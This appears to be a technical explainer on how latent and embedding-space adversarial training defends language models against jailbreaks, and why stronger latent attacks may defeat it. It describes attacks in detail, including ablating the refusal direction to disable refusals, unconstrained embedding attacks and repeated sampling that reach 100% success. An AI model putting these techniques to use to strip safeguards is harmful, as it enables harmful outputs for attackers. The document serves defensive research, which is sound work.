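# How well latent and embedding-space adversarial training holds up against stronger latent attacks

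## Activations, embeddings and perturbation budgets

Latent adversarial training (LAT) and continuous adversarial training (CAT) defend language models against people who try to get harmful answers from them. Developers already train chat models to refuse harmful requests, but the models often comply when someone rewords the request or adds a carefully chosen string of characters. In LAT and CAT, the developer searches for the change to the model's internal numbers that is most likely to produce a harmful answer while the model processes a harmful request, then trains the model to refuse despite that change. A related method, refusal-feature adversarial training (ReFAT), removes one particular component of the internal numbers instead of searching for a change.

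The developer decides how large a perturbation to train against and where in the model to apply it. An attacker can use a larger one or apply it elsewhere. Whether the model still refuses beyond the trained limit depends a good deal on what that limit was, and understanding the limit requires knowing what activations and embeddings are.

### From text to activations

A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It then replaces each token with a vector, its token embedding, from a lookup table. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) writes the embedding that enters the first layer at position $i$ as $x_i^{(1)} = \text{Embed}(t_i)$, where $t_i$ is the token at that position.

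From there the vector passes through the layers of the network (a transformer). Each layer has an attention part, which draws on the current and earlier positions, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a small network that works on one position at a time. Both parts compute an update and add it to what is already there:

$$\tilde{x}_i^{(l)} = x_i^{(l)} + \text{Attn}^{(l)}(x_{1:i}^{(l)}), \qquad x_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{x}_i^{(l)} + \text{MLP}^{(l)}(\tilde{x}_i^{(l)})$$

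This running vector is the residual stream, and its value at a given layer and position is an activation. After the last layer, the model turns the vector into a probability for every token in the vocabulary and uses those probabilities to choose the next token. Because each layer only adds to the stream, a vector inserted at layer 8 is still there at layer 20 unless the layers in between cancel it.

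A person who reaches a model through a company's website or programming interface controls only the tokens. Each token has one fixed embedding, so at any position they can choose only from a finite set of points. Someone who has downloaded the weights performs the additions above on their own machine. They can pause after the embedding lookup, overwrite the vectors with any numbers they like and let the computation continue, or do the same at any later layer. *Soft Prompt Threats* (Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues, 2024) bases its attack on this access. It allows strictly more than typing does because many internal states correspond to no text, as *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (Casper, Schulze and colleagues, 2024) points out.

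Such access now extends to very capable models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put the open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the proprietary frontier on December 3, 2026.

Casper and colleagues perturb activations in the hope that the model will also withstand jailbreaks and hidden triggers that nobody foresaw. They state outright that they are not trying to defend against an attacker with access to the latent space. A model trained their way could therefore fail badly under a latent attack and still do what they wanted. Latent attacks are a real threat, though, to a model whose weights are public.

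### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

The standard definition of adversarial training comes from image recognition. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as two nested optimisation problems:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

Here $x$ is an input, $y$ the correct output, $\theta$ the model's weights and $L$ a loss that grows as the model does worse. In the inner problem, the attacker looks for the perturbation $\delta$, within an allowed set $S$, that increases the loss most. In the outer problem, the developer looks for weights that keep the loss low even under that perturbation.

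In work on language models, $S$ is usually the ball of all perturbations whose length is at most $\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the perturbation budget. Length normally means the L2 norm, the square root of the sum of squared entries.

Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so developers approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD). Starting from some $\delta$, they compute the gradient of the loss, which gives the direction in which a small change to $\delta$ does most damage, and take a step that way. If the step leaves the ball, they pull $\delta$ back to the nearest allowed point:

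$$\delta \leftarrow \delta \cdot \min\left(1, \frac{\varepsilon}{\lVert\delta\rVert_2}\right)$$

With a budget of 0.05, a $\delta$ that has grown to length 0.08 is multiplied by 0.625 and keeps its direction. After several rounds of this, the developer updates the weights against the resulting $\delta$ and moves on to the next batch.

If the loss is small for every $\delta$ in $S$, then no allowed attack succeeds. This guarantee does not cover perturbations outside $S$, and PGD cannot fully verify it because it only samples points inside $S$. Mądry and colleagues restarted their search from 100,000 random points around each of five images and found very similar losses every time. This is reassuring, but they acknowledge that isolated points with much higher loss could exist. Their evidence also comes from small image classifiers.

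Text is made of discrete tokens, so there is no small step from one token to another. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024), which introduced CAT, therefore perturbs the embeddings. The embeddings of an $n$-token prompt become $E(v_1)+\delta_1, \dots, E(v_n)+\delta_n$, with the constraint $\lVert\delta_i\rVert_2 \le \varepsilon$ applied to each token separately. LAT perturbs activations deeper in the network. If $f$ is the part of the network up to some layer and $g$ is the rest, the attacked model computes $g(f(x)+\delta)$ instead of $g(f(x))$.

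The search also needs a goal. An untargeted attack maximises the loss on the desired answer $y$, here a refusal, so any other output counts as success, including gibberish. A targeted attack minimises the loss on a specific harmful answer $\tilde{y}$. Casper and colleagues trained against untargeted perturbations. CAT uses targeted ones, and so does the later version of LAT by Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*.

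### The refusal direction

An attacker can also take something away from the residual stream. Arditi and colleagues ran 13 open chat models, with up to 72 billion parameters, on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. They recorded the activations at the template tokens that follow the user's request, where the model is about to begin its answer. For each layer $l$ and each such position $i$ they averaged the two groups and subtracted:

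$$r_i^{(l)} = \mu_i^{(l)} - \nu_i^{(l)}$$

with $\mu$ the mean over harmful instructions and $\nu$ the mean over harmless ones. This gives one candidate vector per layer and position. They tried each candidate on held-out instructions and kept the one that best switched refusal off when they removed it and on when they added it, with little change to other behaviour. That vector, scaled to length 1, is the refusal direction $\hat{r}$.

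To ablate the direction is to subtract from every activation its component along $\hat{r}$:

$$x' = x - \hat{r}\hat{r}^{\top}x$$

The product $\hat{r}^{\top}x$ is the distance that $x$ extends along $\hat{r}$, and ablation subtracts that much of $\hat{r}$ from $x$. With $\hat{r} = (1, 0)$ and $x = (3, 4)$, the product is 3 and ablation leaves $(0, 4)$. When Arditi and colleagues did this at all layers and token positions, the models largely stopped refusing harmful requests. Adding $r$ at a single layer made the models refuse harmless requests too. They also proved that editing the weights once has exactly the same effect as ablating while the model runs, so an attacker could pass on an altered copy that needs no further intervention.

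Ablating a unit direction $\hat{r}$ from an activation $x$ adds the perturbation $\delta = -(\hat{r}^{\top}x)\,\hat{r}$. Its length, $|\hat{r}^{\top}x|$, depends on the activation and is not bounded by an $\varepsilon$, so ablation might fall inside a given LAT budget at one layer and far outside it at another.

Two papers that both report "ablating the refusal direction" may have run slightly different attacks. Harmless prompts do not necessarily have a zero component along that direction, so setting the component to zero can push activations to values they do not normally take. Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*, saw performance drop markedly when they did this in early experiments. Their attack subtracts the component and then adds back the average component for harmless prompts, using a separate direction for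 each layer.

It is now doubtful that refusal depends on a single direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (February 2026) computes a direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal, finds them geometrically distinct, and reports that several refusal components remain after ablation. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, summarises similar work, including a finding by Zhao and colleagues that models represent "this is harmful" and "I should refuse" separately. The original method is still used, for instance in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026), which computes the direction as a difference of means and subtracts it. The doubt matters for defences like ReFAT because training a model to cope without one direction leaves open whether it would cope if an attacker removed another.

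### Attack success rate, and how judges get it wrong

Most results in this field are attack success rates, meaning the share of harmful requests for which a judge finds that the attack produced a harmful answer. The judge is sometimes just a search for phrases such as "I'm sorry", with any answer that lacks them counted as a success. Schwinn and colleagues note that this method counts nonsense as harmful if it contains no apology, and counts a harmful answer as safe if it opens with one. Most researchers therefore now use another language model as the judge.

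Success rates for the same attacks can differ widely between those judges. Sheshadri and colleagues used two of them, StrongReject and HarmBench. For Llama-3-8B with no added defence, under GCG (a gradient-guided search for a suffix of tokens), the success rate was 19.7% with StrongReject and 59.6% with HarmBench. For Llama-2-7B, under GCG combined with a long prompt full of examples, the rates were 20.8% and 94.9%. Sheshadri and colleagues estimate from reading the outputs that, in some cases, even StrongReject's successes are mostly false positives. The ranking of the defences was much the same under both judges.

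Judges also make the opposite error and label harmful answers as safe. Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, checked the HarmBench judge by hand. They found one false positive among 20 random outputs, and three harmful answers among 20 that the judge had labeled safe. Xhonneux and colleagues found several misses of the same kind. Yu and colleagues average over three judges, which reduces the effect of any single judge's errors but doesn't correct errors they share.

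The set-up can affect the measured success rate as much as the choice of judge does. When Arditi and colleagues removed the refusal direction from Llama-2-7B, the success rate was 22.6% with the model's default system prompt (the standing instructions that precede every conversation) and 79.9% without it. An attacker who has the weights can leave the system prompt out. A jump from near zero to near 100% under one judge and one set-up is therefore much stronger evidence of a real difference than a ten-point gap between two papers.

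### How an attacker can be stronger than the one in training

Each choice the developer made in training is one that an attacker can make differently.

- A larger norm. The attacker raises $\varepsilon$ above the training value, or drops the limit altogether, which makes the attack unconstrained.
- A better or longer search. The budget stays the same, but the attacker uses another optimiser, more steps or several starting points.
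- Other layers. A model trained against perturbations at four layers has seen none at the others, and CAT perturbs only the embeddings.
- Another form of perturbation. Training may use added vectors of limited size, while the attacker appends extra embeddings with no limit on their values, or removes a direction.
- More outputs. The attacker lets the model answer many times under the same attack and keeps the worst answer.

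A better search can make an attack far more successful, as it did against circuit breakers, a prominent defence. Circuit breakers train a model so that its internal representations of harmful output diverge from their original form. The original paper reported that an unconstrained embedding attack succeeded against its Llama-3-8B model only 9.6% of the time. Schwinn and Geisler changed the attack's optimiser and starting point, without using more computation, and succeeded 51.7% of the time against the same model. Much of the model's apparent robustness had come from the original search getting stuck, a problem known as gradient masking. Schwinn and Geisler therefore treat unconstrained attacks as a sanity check. An attacker who can set the input vectors to anything should nearly always succeed, so high reported robustness is a reason to suspect that the attack was too weak.

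Sampling then raised the attack success rate on the same model from 51.7% to 100%. Schwinn and Geisler generated 20 answers per request during the search and counted the attack as successful if any was harmful. In earlier experiments by Schwinn and colleagues on ordinary models, sampling repeatedly had also raised the success rate from 68.5% to 100%. Simple probability shows why the effect is so large. If each answer had an independent 10% chance of being harmful, the probability of at least one harmful answer in 20 would be $1 - 0.9^{20}$, or about 88%. Real answers from one attack are not independent, so the true figure could be lower, but a defence that looks 90% effective on single answers may offer little protection against an attacker who samples repeatedly.

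These advantages add up, and published attacks often combine several. The attack by Schwinn and colleagues uses freely chosen extra embeddings, no norm limit and repeated answers. When it breaks a model trained against perturbations within a small ball, the headline result doesn't show which of these advantages were responsible.

### The arithmetic of a budget

In a typical case, Xhonneux and colleagues set the ball's radius $\varepsilon$ relative to the average length of a model's token embeddings, choosing 0.05 for Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B. If every embedding had length 1, each token could move by at most 0.05.

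Suppose the prompt has 20 tokens and the attacker uses the full budget on each. The joint length of the perturbation is

$$\sqrt{20 \times 0.05^2} = 0.05\sqrt{20} \approx 0.22$$

Replacing one word with another can move an embedding much further than this. Two embeddings of length 1 at right angles are $\sqrt{1^2+1^2} \approx 1.41$ apart, which is 28 times the budget for one token and more than six times the joint length of all 20 perturbations. Related words may have closer embeddings, but even at a cosine similarity of 0.5 the distance is 1, or 20 times the budget for one token. Two tokens would need a cosine similarity of about 0.999 for the distance between them to fit within that budget.

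Swapping a single token therefore moves the input far outside the region that training covered. A suffix attack such as GCG moves it further still, because it adds tokens where the original prompt had none, and no $\delta_i$ of any size can lengthen a prompt. Even if training had achieved the min-max guarantee perfectly, the guarantee would cover no real text except the training prompts themselves. If CAT makes a model more resistant to text attacks, the resistance has generalised from tiny continuous perturbations to large discrete changes. Xhonneux and colleagues explicitly pose this generalisation as their research question.

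A larger budget doesn't close the gap. The highest value in their paper is 0.3, which still leaves an orthogonal token almost five budgets away. (The paper is inconsistent on this point: the main text gives 0.1 for the models Gemma and Phi-3-Mini, and an appendix table gives 0.3 for the CAT versions of the same two.)

### Budgets without a common scale

Comparing the defences by $\varepsilon$ doesn't show which one trained against the largest perturbations, because the numbers measure different things. Two papers from 2026 illustrate the problem. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) uses LAT to defend against jailbreaks, and *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) uses it to stop models from leaking information.

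| Work | What changes | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Xhonneux and colleagues | Embedding of each prompt token | L2 norm per token, relative to average embedding length; 0.05 for Llama-2-7B |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | Residual stream at layers 8, 16, 24 and 30 | Separate L2 limit at each layer, chosen by trial |
| *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* | Embeddings and residual stream at layers 8, 16 and 24 | L2 norm below 6.0 |
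| *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* | Latent activations | L2 norm of 2.0 |
| Schwinn and colleagues (attack) | Extra embeddings next to the prompt | None |
| Arditi and colleagues (attack) | Component along $\hat{r}$, at all layers and positions | None |

Budgets of 0.05 and 6.0 can't be compared directly, because the first is a fraction of an embedding's length and the second is an absolute length in the residual stream. A perturbation of length 6.0 is large for an activation of length 10 but small for one of length 200. It also matters whether a limit applies to each token or to the whole prompt. A joint $\ell_2$ limit of 6.0, spread evenly over 20 tokens, allows each token about 1.3. If a method perturbs several layers, the residual stream carries the earlier perturbations forward, so four perturbations of length $\varepsilon$ in the same direction can add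 up to $4\varepsilon$ by the last perturbed layer, before counting the effects of the layers in between.

Even within one layer, an L2 ball fits activations poorly because they vary far more along some directions than others. A perturbation of a given length can be routine in one direction and far outside the normal range in another. Sheshadri and colleagues call the ball "arguably unnatural" for this reason. In one experiment on making a model forget specific knowledge, they rescaled the space to allow larger perturbations along directions with more natural variation. The model forgot less of that knowledge, but its general ability suffered less damage. Casper and colleagues also tried a normalised distance and saw no clear difference. They acknowledge that the size of a latent perturbation is hard to interpret and hard to choose in a principled way.

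Comparisons are therefore most informative when they use a single model and layer and the attacker's budget is given as a multiple of the one used in training.

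## How the defences are trained

The loss functions in CAT and targeted LAT come from Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense (R2D2), a method that trains against adversarial text. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) introduced R2D2 and the HarmBench judge a few months before CAT or targeted LAT appeared.

### R2D2 and the toward and away losses

R2D2 uses GCG as its attacker. Running GCG from scratch takes about 20 minutes per prompt on a model with 7 billion parameters, which is far too slow to repeat for every training example. Mazeika and colleagues therefore keep a pool of 180 attacked prompts and improve the attacks as the model trains. At each of 500 training steps, they draw eight prompts from the pool, run five steps of GCG on each against the current model, and then update the model against the results. Every 50 steps, they reset a fifth of the pool to keep it varied. Each prompt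 is drawn about 22 times on average, so it receives roughly 110 GCG steps, or fewer if it is reset along the way.

Write $p_\theta(a \mid x, \delta)$ for the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives answer $a$ to prompt $x$ under attack $\delta$. Let $y$ be a refusal and $\tilde{y}$ a harmful answer. R2D2 minimises the sum of three losses:

- The toward loss, $-\log p_\theta(y \mid x, \delta)$, which falls as the refusal becomes more likely.
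- The away loss, $-\log\left(1 - p_\theta(\tilde{y} \mid x, \delta)\right)$, which falls as the harmful answer becomes less likely.
- An ordinary fine-tuning loss on UltraChat, a collection of harmless conversations.

Without the third loss, a model could do well on the other two by refusing everything. All the methods that follow need a safeguard against this, and they use different ones.

### Untargeted LAT

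Casper and colleagues solve the standard min-max problem, but they search over perturbations to the output of one hidden layer instead of over text. In their experiments on Llama-2-7B, they use layer 4 of 32. They run the text through the network up to that layer and use PGD to search for the added vectors that make the model worst at predicting the text. They then update the weights so that the model predicts the text well despite the perturbation.

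This stage of training uses 10,000 examples of desirable text and no harmful examples. The researchers had first trained the model on a mixture of desirable and undesirable text, with some hidden triggers planted in it, so that there would be something to remove. Untargeted LAT is the simplest of the methods because it has no away loss and no separate loss to protect usefulness. It has no harmful answer to move away from, and its training data is already the kind of text the model should produce.

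Training limits the perturbation $\delta$ in two ways. Its norm must stay within the budget $\varepsilon$. Casper and colleagues also clip any value that, after $\delta$ is added, falls outside the range of the unperturbed activations in the same batch, to keep the attack from reaching irrelevant parts of the activation space. An attacker at test time has no reason to respect either limit, so an attack can go beyond what the model was trained on without exceeding $\varepsilon$, by producing values outside that range.

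For each task, they train several models with different perturbation budgets $\varepsilon$, check each at several points during training, and plot performance on clean data against robustness. They also train control models with random perturbations of the same norm, to separate the effect of a deliberate search from that of added noise. When they compare layers in a text classifier, they set $\varepsilon$ to a fixed proportion of the activation norm, which is about the closest thing to a common scale in this literature.

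### Targeted LAT

Sheshadri and colleagues direct the search for perturbations towards a specific harmful answer, so that training targets the failure the defence is meant to prevent. Each training example contains a harmful request, a harmful answer and a refusal. They generated the requests with Mistral-7B, the harmful answers with Zephyr-7B, which tends to comply with such requests, and the refusals with Llama-2-7B.

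The attack and the defence have mirror-image losses:

$$L_{\text{attack}} = -\log p_\theta(\tilde{y} \mid x, \delta) - \log\big(1 - p_\theta(y \mid x, \delta)\big)$$

$$L_{\text{defence}} = -\log p_\theta(y \mid x, \delta) - \log\big(1 - p_\theta(\tilde{y} \mid x, \delta)\big)$$

The second is R2D2's toward and away losses, with a latent perturbation where R2D2 has a suffix. One training step goes as follows.

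1. PGD searches for perturbations that minimise $L_{\text{attack}}$. For the jailbreak experiments it adds them to the residual stream at layers 8, 16, 24 and 30 and optimises all four together, with a separate L2 limit at each layer.
2. The developer holds the perturbations fixed and changes the weights to reduce $L_{\text{defence}}$.
3. The developer adds a loss on harmless data, always computed with no perturbation present.

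The defence perturbs only the prompt positions. The search optimises the perturbations with the harmful answer in the model's input, and the defence then trains the model on a refusal, which has different words and usually a different length, so a vector fitted to the tenth token of the harmful answer would have no sensible counterpart in the refusal. Training therefore never directly perturbs the positions where the model writes its answer, although the perturbations affect those positions through attention to the prompt. An attacker who runs the weights can intervene directly at both prompt and answer positions.

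Sheshadri and colleagues use two different losses on harmless data. For Llama-2-7B they fine-tune on UltraChat, as R2D2 does. For Llama-3-8B they penalise the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the original model, with frozen weights $\theta^*$, and the model in training:

$$L_{\text{benign}} = \text{KL}\big[\,p_{\theta^*}(\cdot \mid x)\;\|\;p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\big]$$

The KL penalty is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities to every possible answer, and it grows as they diverge. Fine-tuning on UltraChat trains a model to imitate the answers in UltraChat, even if the model could already give better ones, whereas the KL penalty only trains it to keep behaving as it did before. The researchers generally got better performance with the penalty, and suspect that this is because mediocre data harms a capable model more.

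To defend against jailbreaks, Sheshadri and colleagues start with refusal training, add embedding-space adversarial training similar to CAT, and then add the latent attack. A low attack success rate for the final model therefore reflects all three. Measuring what the latent attack contributes requires comparing the final model with their intermediate model, which is trained with everything except that attack.

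The paper sets the training budget $\varepsilon$ by a sweep in every experiment but gives no values for the jailbreak runs. Anyone who wanted to attack the model at exactly twice that budget would presumably have to find the value in the released code.

For other tasks, Sheshadri and colleagues keep the same cycle and change the losses. To remove hidden triggers, they train the model to prefer a harmless answer to a harmful one while perturbations at layers 4, 12, 20 and 28 push it the other way. To make a model forget dangerous knowledge, they let the perturbation pull the model toward the text it should forget. In one of the forgetting experiments, perturbing an earlier layer required a smaller $\varepsilon$, because a larger one kept the model from forgetting. So developers can't prepare for stronger attacks simply by training with a bigger perturbation budget, because beyond some size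 the training stops working. Sheshadri and colleagues describe LAT as hard to tune in general, with results that depend on the data, the layers and the perturbation size.

### CAT

Xhonneux and colleagues apply the perturbation earlier, to the token embeddings of the prompt. For each harmful request, the search takes ten steps, each of which moves the perturbation so as to make the harmful answer more likely:

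$$\delta^{t+1} = \delta^t + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}\big(\nabla_\delta \log p_\theta(\tilde{y} \mid x, \delta^t)\big)$$

The sign function keeps only the direction of each entry of the gradient, so every entry of $\delta$ changes by the same amount $\alpha$.

Ten steps may not always use up the budget of $\varepsilon$ per token. A signed step on a vector with $k$ entries has length $\alpha\sqrt{k}$. Llama-2-7B's embeddings have 4,096 entries, and the paper lists $\alpha = 0.0001$ for this model, so one step has length 0.0064 and ten steps cover at most 0.064. The budget is 0.05 times the average embedding length, so if $\alpha$ is in the same units as the embeddings, the search can use all of it only when that average is at most about 1.28. If the average is larger, the model was trained against perturbations smaller than its stated $\varepsilon$.

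With the perturbation in hand, CAT minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[-\tfrac{1}{2}\log p_\theta(y \mid x, \delta) + \tfrac{1}{2}\log p_\theta(\tilde{y} \mid x, \delta)\Big] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{utility}}\big[-\log p_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

The first expectation contains the toward and away losses, and the last term is ordinary fine-tuning on UltraChat with no attack. Losses like these, which directly reward a model for making some text unlikely, are called unlikelihood losses. The refusal $y$ is always the same sentence, "Sorry, I can't do that." Seven in eight training examples are harmless conversations. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) still describes CAT as an adversarial loss plus a utility loss, with PGD generating the perturbations.

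The away loss here is $\log p$, whereas R2D2 and targeted LAT use $-\log(1-p)$. The two behave very differently once the harmful answer is unlikely. Suppose training reduces the probability of a harmful token from 1% to 0.01%. The loss $-\log(1-p)$ falls by only about 0.01, and from there training does little to lower the probability further. The loss $\log p$ falls by 4.6, and falls by another 4.6 for each further factor of 100, with no lower bound. Xhonneux and colleagues tried R2D2's version and couldn't find a model that was both robust and reasonably useful. Sheshadri and colleagues used it without reporting this problem, so its effect probably depends on the rest of the set-up.

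A loss with no floor needs a brake. In early experiments the away loss took over, and the models with the most extreme values stopped answering harmless requests. Xhonneux and colleagues therefore set cutoffs, in most runs 0.5 for the toward loss and −5 for the away loss. Past the cutoff, the slope of the loss drops to a thousandth of its normal value. If the losses are averages over tokens, as is common, the pressure nearly stops once the model gives each token of the refusal a probability of about 61%, or each token of the harmful answer one of about 0.7%. (The formula printed in the main text flattens the loss above the cutoff, which would do the reverse. The appendix describes clamping values below it, and only that version makes sense.)

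### CAPO

The second algorithm in the paper does without harmless data. Continuous adversarial preference optimisation (CAPO) builds on identity preference optimisation (IPO), a way of training a model to prefer one answer to another while staying close to where it started. It measures how far the preference has moved:

$$h = \log\frac{p_\theta(y \mid x, \delta)}{p_{\theta_0}(y \mid x)} - \log\frac{p_\theta(\tilde{y} \mid x, \delta)}{p_{\theta_0}(\tilde{y} \mid x)}$$

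and then minimises $\left(h - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$, where $\theta_0$ stands for the original weights and $\beta$ is a constant.

With $\beta = 0.25$ the target for $h$ is 2. Suppose the original model, with no attack, prefers the refusal to the harmful answer by 10 units of log probability, and the attack reduces the current model's preference to 4. Then $h = 4 - 10 = -6$ and the loss is $(-6-2)^2 = 64$. Training pushes the preference under attack up to 12, where the loss is zero. If it overshoots to 15, the loss rises again to 9. CAPO thus trains the model to prefer refusal slightly more under attack than the original did without one, and it can drop the utility data because it penalises any stronger preference.

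The perturbation applies only to the model being trained. In experiments with a related loss, training became unstable when Xhonneux and colleagues also gave the original model the perturbed prompt. They suggest that the original model's answers to the clean prompt are a good standard for how likely a refusal should be, and that perturbing the prompt spoils that standard.

### The budgets of CAT and CAPO

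The table below gives the conflicting values of $\varepsilon$ for Gemma and Phi-3-Mini, and also includes the CAPO versions. All values are fractions of the average embedding length.

| Model | Main text | Appendix, CAT | Appendix, CAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Phi-3-Mini | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.05 |
| Zephyr-7B | 0.075 | 0.075 | – |
| Mistral-7B | 0.05 | 0.05 | – |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.05 | 0.05 | – |

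The main text's figure of 0.1 would fit if it described only Gemma's CAPO version, but nothing in the paper resolves the values for Phi-3-Mini. The conflict matters for any test of larger perturbations. An embedding attack with a budget of 0.3 would equal the Phi-3-Mini CAT model's training limit if the appendix is right, but would be three times that limit if the main text is right. The same budget could be six times the CAPO version's limit.

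Xhonneux and colleagues also trained seven versions of Gemma with CAPO, varying $\varepsilon$ and $\beta$. The main text reports that larger budgets made the model more robust and less useful. The appendix reports the opposite. As $\varepsilon$ grew from 0.0125 to 0.1, the model became easier for GCG to attack, and its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, rose from 0 to about 0.39. The main text's version fits earlier work on adversarial training, and the appendix may have the axis backwards. Both describe a trade-off between robustness and usefulness. A highly robust model that scores 0 on MMLU is hard to attack mainly because it has stopped answering.

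### ReFAT

Yu and colleagues suppress the refusal direction directly instead of searching for attacks, and they train the model to refuse without it. This approach assumes that all successful attacks work by suppressing that direction.

Every four training steps, they recompute the refusal direction at each layer from 32 harmful and 32 harmless prompts, because the weights change during training and the direction moves with them. At each step they then remove the direction from the activations of the harmful prompts with probability 0.5, and train on

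$$-\,0.5\,\log p_\theta(y \mid x, \text{direction removed}) \;-\; 0.5\,\log p_\theta(y \mid x)$$

plus an ordinary loss on harmless requests. There is no away loss, so the method needs no harmful answers. The intact half of the training keeps the model refusing when nobody is attacking it. The harmless data includes 150 requests from XSTest, a set of questions that sound dangerous but aren't, to discourage the model from refusing on the strength of a single alarming word.

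The listed settings remove the direction only at layers 8 to 32 for Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, and layers 7 to 28 for Gemma-7B, although the paper's formulas suggest removal at every layer. Yu and colleagues tried removing it at all layers and at the last 75%, 50% and 25%, and found training most stable with the last 75% or 50%.

It is also slightly unclear how much of the refusal component is removed in training, because the formula and the accompanying text differ. Suppose harmful prompts extend 5 units along the refusal direction on average and harmless ones 1 unit, so the difference of means has length 4. For a harmful prompt that extends 7 units, the training formula subtracts the difference of means, which leaves 3. The text describes removing the whole component, which leaves 0. The attack that Yu and colleagues use for testing sets the component to the harmless average, which is 1.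 The subtraction and the test attack give the same result for an average harmful prompt, since $5 - 4 = 1$, but they differ for prompts above or below that average. Yu and colleagues left the harmless average out of training because it took extra computation and made little difference in early trials.

ReFAT has no $\varepsilon$. The distance between harmful and harmless prompts in the current model sets the size of the perturbation, which can be large. But the perturbation has only one direction per layer, whereas a search can choose any direction within its $\varepsilon$-ball.

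Two experiments motivate this focus on one direction. In the first, Yu and colleagues took prompts from GCG, PAIR (where one language model rewrites the prompt to fool another) and two other text attacks that had broken a model. They then reset the component of the model's activations along the refusal direction to its usual value for harmful requests, and the attacks mostly stopped working. This is good evidence that text attacks on ordinary models work by changing that component, but it doesn't show how they would work on a model that has learned to refuse without it.

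The second experiment is weaker. They compared the refusal direction with 99 random directions of the same length and found that the refusal direction taken from the last few layers was among those that most reduced the model's preference for refusing. They conclude that it approximates the worst case, but doing more damage than most random directions is little evidence of this. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a random vector of length 1 typically has a component of only about 1/64 along any particular direction, so nearly all random vectors have little component along the directions the model is sensitive to. To support the claim, they would need to compare the refusal direction with a perturbation found by gradient search, as in LAT.

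### What the training costs

Researchers compare these methods by counting forward passes, in which the model processes an input, and backward passes, which compute gradients. The counts in the three papers cover slightly different things.

| Method | Forward/backward passes per example (Yu and colleagues) | Total passes in training (Xhonneux and colleagues) | Compute relative to plain refusal training (Sheshadri and colleagues) |
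|---|---|---|---|
| R2D2 | 2,566 / 6 | 165,632,000 | 6,558 |
| CAT | 11 / 11 | 234,000 | 9 |
| CAPO | – | 552,960 | – |
| Targeted LAT | 11 / 11 | – | 9 |
| ReFAT | 1.5 / 1 | – | – |

R2D2's figure is so high because each GCG step tests 512 candidate changes to the text, and each candidate needs a forward pass. Five steps take $5 \times 513 = 2{,}565$ forward passes, plus one for the training itself. CAT takes ten gradient steps, each with one forward and one backward pass. Adding latent attacks at four layers adds no passes by this count, since one backward pass gives the gradients at every layer.

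ReFAT needs an extra half pass because it recomputes the direction from 64 prompts every four steps, which averages 16 prompts per step for a batch of 32. Gemma-7B was trained with a batch size of 8, so the same calculation gives two extra passes, though the paper lists 1.5 passes for that model as well.

Some of the published ratios for training computation need correcting. Xhonneux and colleagues' headline figure of 299 times less computation than R2D2 is for CAPO, and their totals give about 708 for CAT. CAPO needs more computation than CAT because every example in its batches is harmful and needs an attack, compared with one in eight of CAT's. ReFAT needs about 1,030 times fewer forward and backward passes combined than R2D2. Yu and colleagues report 1,700, which is the ratio for forward passes alone. Compared with CAT and LAT, ReFAT needs about 9 times fewer combined passes, close to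 the 10 they report.

A larger doubt is whether R2D2 needed 165 million passes. That total assumes 2,000 training steps with 32 attacked prompts each, settings that Xhonneux and colleagues took from R2D2's code repository, but the paper by Mazeika and colleagues reports 500 steps with eight prompts each. With those numbers, the same formula gives about 10.5 million passes, 45 times as many as CAT and 19 times as many as CAPO. Running times also suggest a lower total. Xhonneux and colleagues measured 1,568 seconds per R2D2 update on one A100 processor, or about 870 GPU-hours for 2,000 updates. Mazeika and colleagues needed 16 hours on eight A100s, or 128 GPU-hours, and *MixAT* (2025) likewise gives a figure of over 100 GPU-hours for a model of that size.

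Counting forward and backward passes overstates how much compute continuous attacks save over text attacks such as GCG, because a forward pass takes less compute than a backward pass and GCG can evaluate its hundreds of candidates in parallel. Sheshadri and colleagues found that their method used over 700 times fewer passes than R2D2 but only about 36 times fewer GPU-hours. That saving is still enough to move a job from a small cluster to a single processor, which explains why continuous attacks have caught on. Papers from 2026, such as *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026), still treat continuous adversarial training (CAT) as the efficient alternative to training on text. *MixAT* adds some text attacks to CAT at a comparable running time, according to *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026).

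Because latent and embedding-space attacks take little compute, training could also use a stronger search, with more steps or several restarts. Xhonneux and colleagues instead tried CAPO with a single attack step equal in size to the full perturbation budget. In a preliminary test on Gemma against GCG, this improved robustness about as much as the multi-step version.

### What each method perturbs

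The last column below lists places where training never chose a perturbation, even if the effects of one from an earlier layer reached them.

| Method | What training perturbs | Limit on size | What it does not perturb |
|---|---|---|---|
| R2D2 | Tokens in a suffix | Fixed number of tokens | Embeddings and activations that no text produces |
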